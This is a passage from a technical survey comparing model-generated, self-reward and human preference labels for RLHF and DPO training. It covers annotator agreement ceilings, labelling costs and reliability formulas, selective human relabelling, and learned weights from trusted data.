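| Helpful dialogue, win rate against the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, the policy trained on model labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Its advantage on harmlessness was significant.

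PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the policy, so these labels were not self-rewards. A second experiment used PaLM 2 XS to label summaries. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large model. The policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large model's labels. Many of the small model's errors may have averaged out when the reward model learned from the whole dataset.

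Lee and colleagues then tested an actual self-reward on helpful dialogue. The starting policy and the judge were the same version of PaLM 2 XS, and the judge's probability-weighted grade from 1 to 10 served directly as the reward. The trained policy beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons, close to the 64% achieved by a policy trained on human labels. The researchers did not compare these two policies directly. The judge also stayed frozen during training, so the result provides little evidence about repeated self-rewarding, where training can damage the judge.

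All of these experiments used reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, with no reward model to smooth out errors, so wrong labels may matter more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) offers some evidence on this. It labels pairs from Anthropic's dialogues with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and compares training on these labels with training on the original 50,000, which used a hundred times as much human annotation.

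When four people compared the trained models' answers, DPO with probe labels did worse than DPO with the original labels but clearly better than DPO with random ones. With IPO, a variant of DPO that gives every margin a fixed target, the probe labels did better than both the original and random labels. The paper found DPO the most sensitive to label noise, which makes sense because plain DPO sets no target and keeps widening the margin even when a label is wrong. The ranking is tentative because the human evaluation covered only 250 pairs of answers across six comparisons, or about 42 each. The probe also learned from human labels, so the experiment tests whether human judgement can be extended to more data rather than replaced.

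### How often people agree

Human labels are an imperfect standard because people often disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population. If 70% of people prefer one birthday message to another, a single annotator picks that message with probability 0.7. More generally, if a share p of people prefer one answer, two annotators agree with probability

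$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If 70% of people prefer one of two messages (p = 0.7), two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular message would agree with a random person 70% of the time. It can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it has no information they lack.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier figures for agreement between people on summaries and dialogue. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of answers to questions in Chinese, using three doctoral students and six language models. The table combines these figures with those from Lee and colleagues and the earlier MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues.

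| Task | Between people | Between people and a model | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 73–77% | 78.0% (PaLM 2 Large) | Model's label converted to a choice |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% for both dialogue tasks | 69.1% (PaLM 2 Large) | Model's label converted to a choice |
| Harmless dialogue | 63% for both dialogue tasks | 72.1% (PaLM 2 Large) | Model's label converted to a choice |
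| Questions in Chinese | 77–80% | 79–89% (GPT-4) | People could choose a tie |
| MT-Bench questions | 81% | 85% (GPT-4) | Ties excluded |

The rows are not directly comparable. A tie option gives annotators another way to disagree, while excluding ties removes many of the closest pairs. For the summaries, Lee and colleagues also measured the model only on pairs where the human annotator had expressed a strong preference, so its 78.0% agreement comes from easier pairs than the 73–77% agreement between people.

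The formula also gives a ceiling on how often any labeller, human or machine, can match one person's choices. If two people agree on 63% of dialogue pairs and opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, p is about 0.76, so the ceiling is about 76%. It is lower if some pairs divide opinion more than others. PaLM 2 Large's 69% to 72% may therefore be close to the best possible score on that data.

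In the study by Jin and colleagues, the models agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, more than any two of the students did. This may be because models are less noisy than people or because they share biases, and agreement alone can't distinguish the two. The students were all computer-science researchers from one country, so they don't represent the range of people who might use a model.

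### What people can add

In early human preference datasets, crowd workers or volunteers compared answers from fairly weak models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset of 40,476 comparisons across four kinds of task, made by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions.

| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
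| General | 18,638 | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree |
| Programming | 8,857 | Software engineering experience |
| Other languages | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

The answers came from 17 models. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models.

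Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements that agreed most closely for each pair. They dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, and any pair for which an annotator had rejected both answers. They treated pairs whose average rounded to zero as ties, which they kept in the published dataset but left out of the reward-model training data. They report a weighted Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after discarding the outlying judgements, so it describes agreement in the cleaned data rather than among the original judgements.

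Annotators like these can supply information that the policy lacks, whereas a self-reward can draw only on information the policy already has. If the policy assigns high probability to the false claim that refrigerators make bread stale by drying it out, its self-rewards may all miss the mistake, but a person can look up the answer. An experienced programmer may notice that code will be hard to maintain, and a fluent speaker of Korean may notice that an answer is grammatical but rude.

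People may disagree on questions that have no correct answer, such as how blunt medical advice should be or whether an answer about religion should take a position. Developers can use a policy to estimate how opinion divides, but only people can report what they prefer. Developers must still decide whose preferences count, and labels from one group of annotators do not settle that. The filtering in HelpSteer3-Preference removes some of the pairs on which people disagree most, which makes the labels cleaner but loses evidence of real disagreement.

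Besides people, outside information can come from running code against tests or from a stronger model, which may supply facts the policy lacks. Outside labels may add little when the policy's own samples already indicate the right answer. On school-level mathematics, for example, the vote-based method ScPO scored within a point of training on known answers.

### The cost and noise of human labels

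Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliable one person's rating is. They paid participants in the United States $12 an hour to rate pairs of answers from 1 to 100, with about nine people rating each answer. A text comparison took 79 seconds on average, so each judgement cost about 26 cents in wages. At that rate, judging each of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs once would cost about $16,000, and judging each nine times would cost about $142,000, before any fees or checking. Specialists would cost more. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labelling was over ten times cheaper than human labelling.

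For text, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.241. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from differences between raters or random noise. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the reliability of one rating. With ρ = 0.241, this gives 0.49 for three raters, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine. The researchers call values from about 0.5 moderate and those from 0.75 good.

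Unreliable human labels do more harm in evaluation than in training. During training, random errors partly cancel out across thousands of pairs, so one label on each of many pairs may be more useful than nine labels on each of a few. A developer who checks a self-reward against 200 human labels can't rely on errors cancelling out in this way. If each label comes from one person, a good self-reward may appear inaccurate because the labels are noisy.

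Some human errors are also systematic. The participants gave higher ratings to longer answers and to whichever answer they saw second. More labels would not remove these biases, although researchers can balance the order of the answers. About 9% of those assigned to rate text failed a check in which they compared a coherent answer with a nonsensical one.

Human labelling is also slow compared with a training run, and an existing human dataset only covers answers that other models wrote earlier. A fair comparison would set repeated self-rewarding against paying for new human labels in every round, which is the expense that self-rewarding is meant to avoid.

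### Sending selected pairs to people

A developer can reduce the cost of human labelling by letting a model label most pairs and asking people to label the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o, trains a reward model on them, and uses that model's scores to look for labels that are probably wrong. People correct those labels, and the process repeats.

On Anthropic's dialogues, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. These gains are large, but they are in the reward model's accuracy, not in the performance of a DPO policy. Agreement of 63% between people implies a ceiling of about 76% on accuracy. The 89.6% is well above that, so the test labels were probably more consistent than ordinary single judgements.

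Paying people to label the pairs on which the model is least sure can waste money. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same answers as their participants. People tended to agree with one another when its ratings of two answers were far apart. One person's choice matched that of the full panel on 76% to 78% of the prompts with the widest gaps, but on only 49% to 52% of those with the narrowest, which is no better than chance.

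They suggest asking two people about prompts with a wide gap and three about the rest, which would save about a third of the annotation cost on the wide-gap prompts. But the model can be wrong even when the gap is wide. If the policy gives the drying explanation a much higher score than the starch one, a rule based only on its uncertainty will never send that pair to a person. Some human labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs, including those on which the policy is confident.

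Random checks can also correct a loss for bias in the model's labels. Suppose a model has labelled all N pairs and people have labelled a random sample of n. One possible corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}}\big(\ell_{\text{human}}-\ell_{\text{model}}\big)$$

where ℓ is the DPO loss under the label named in the subscript. On average, this equals the loss from having people label every pair. The second sum is zero wherever the two labels agree. Where they disagree, the difference is −m, with m measured in favour of the person's choice, so the correction pushes towards that choice with a constant strength that never fades. With few human labels, a handful of disagreements could dominate training.

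*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies this combination of many model labels and few human ones. Its experiments simulate the model's labels by flipping 40% of the true ones at random, then restore the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. Random flips, which the SeRA experiments also used, are an easier test than a real model's systematic mistakes.

### Learning weights from trusted data

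Human labels can also determine how much the other labels count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each training pair a weight and adjust the weights to improve the trained model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs. For a single training step with learning rate η, the effect of pair i's weight on the trusted loss L′ is approximately

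$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta L' \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

A pair gains weight if training on it also lowers the trusted loss, meaning the two gradients point in similar directions, and loses weight if training on it raises that loss. Driss and colleagues trace this effect over long stretches of training because looking only one step ahead worked much worse.

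Weights learned from trusted data differ from the earlier weights, which measure a scorer's confidence. A self-reward can strongly favour the wrong answer to the bread question and give the pair a high weight. A learned weight can fall in that case, provided the trusted pairs contain something that exposes the error.

Their experiments trained reward models, mostly with 500 million parameters, on 155,577 comparisons by visitors to Arena, the public site for comparing models. The trusted set contained 6,796 science, mathematics and programming pairs, labelled by qualified people or checked against known answers. Without weights, the loss on separate test pairs of the same kind was 0.663, little better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. General human labels can evidently be a poor guide to a specialist subject, even in large numbers.

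Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena pairs and compared three training sets: 45,000 pairs with human labels, 110,000 with Gemini's, and both together. Without weights, the human labels alone did best, Gemini's alone did worst, and the mixture came in between. Lee and colleagues had also found that adding model labels to human ones brought no improvement. With learned weights, training on Gemini's labels did almost as well as training on human ones, and the mixture did better than either. The sets differed in size and in the pairs they contained, so the comparison tests a realistic budget rather than the relative value of individual labels.

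The method still needs human effort, but the trusted set can be small. When the researchers had a fixed number of specialist pairs, they got the best results by reserving 250 for learning weights and training on the rest. They could also learn a rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text, then apply it to new pairs and to models of up to 7 billion parameters.

None of these experiments used self-rewards or DPO. The weighted loss has the same form as the weighted DPO loss, so a developer could try learning how much to trust each self-labelled pair. However, the policy's mistakes change between rounds of self-rewarding, so weights learned in the first round might not suit the third.

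### Who labels the data in practice

Published practice is mixed. Lambert writes that AI feedback can either replace human labels or add to them. The DPO labels for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 record only which Qwen model wrote each answer, so they came from neither people nor self-rewards.

Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, directly or through contractors, despite having some of the strongest models. This suggests that the companies considered expert judgement worth paying for. However, the experts may have been writing prompts, grading finished models or checking an automatic judge rather than labelling DPO pairs.
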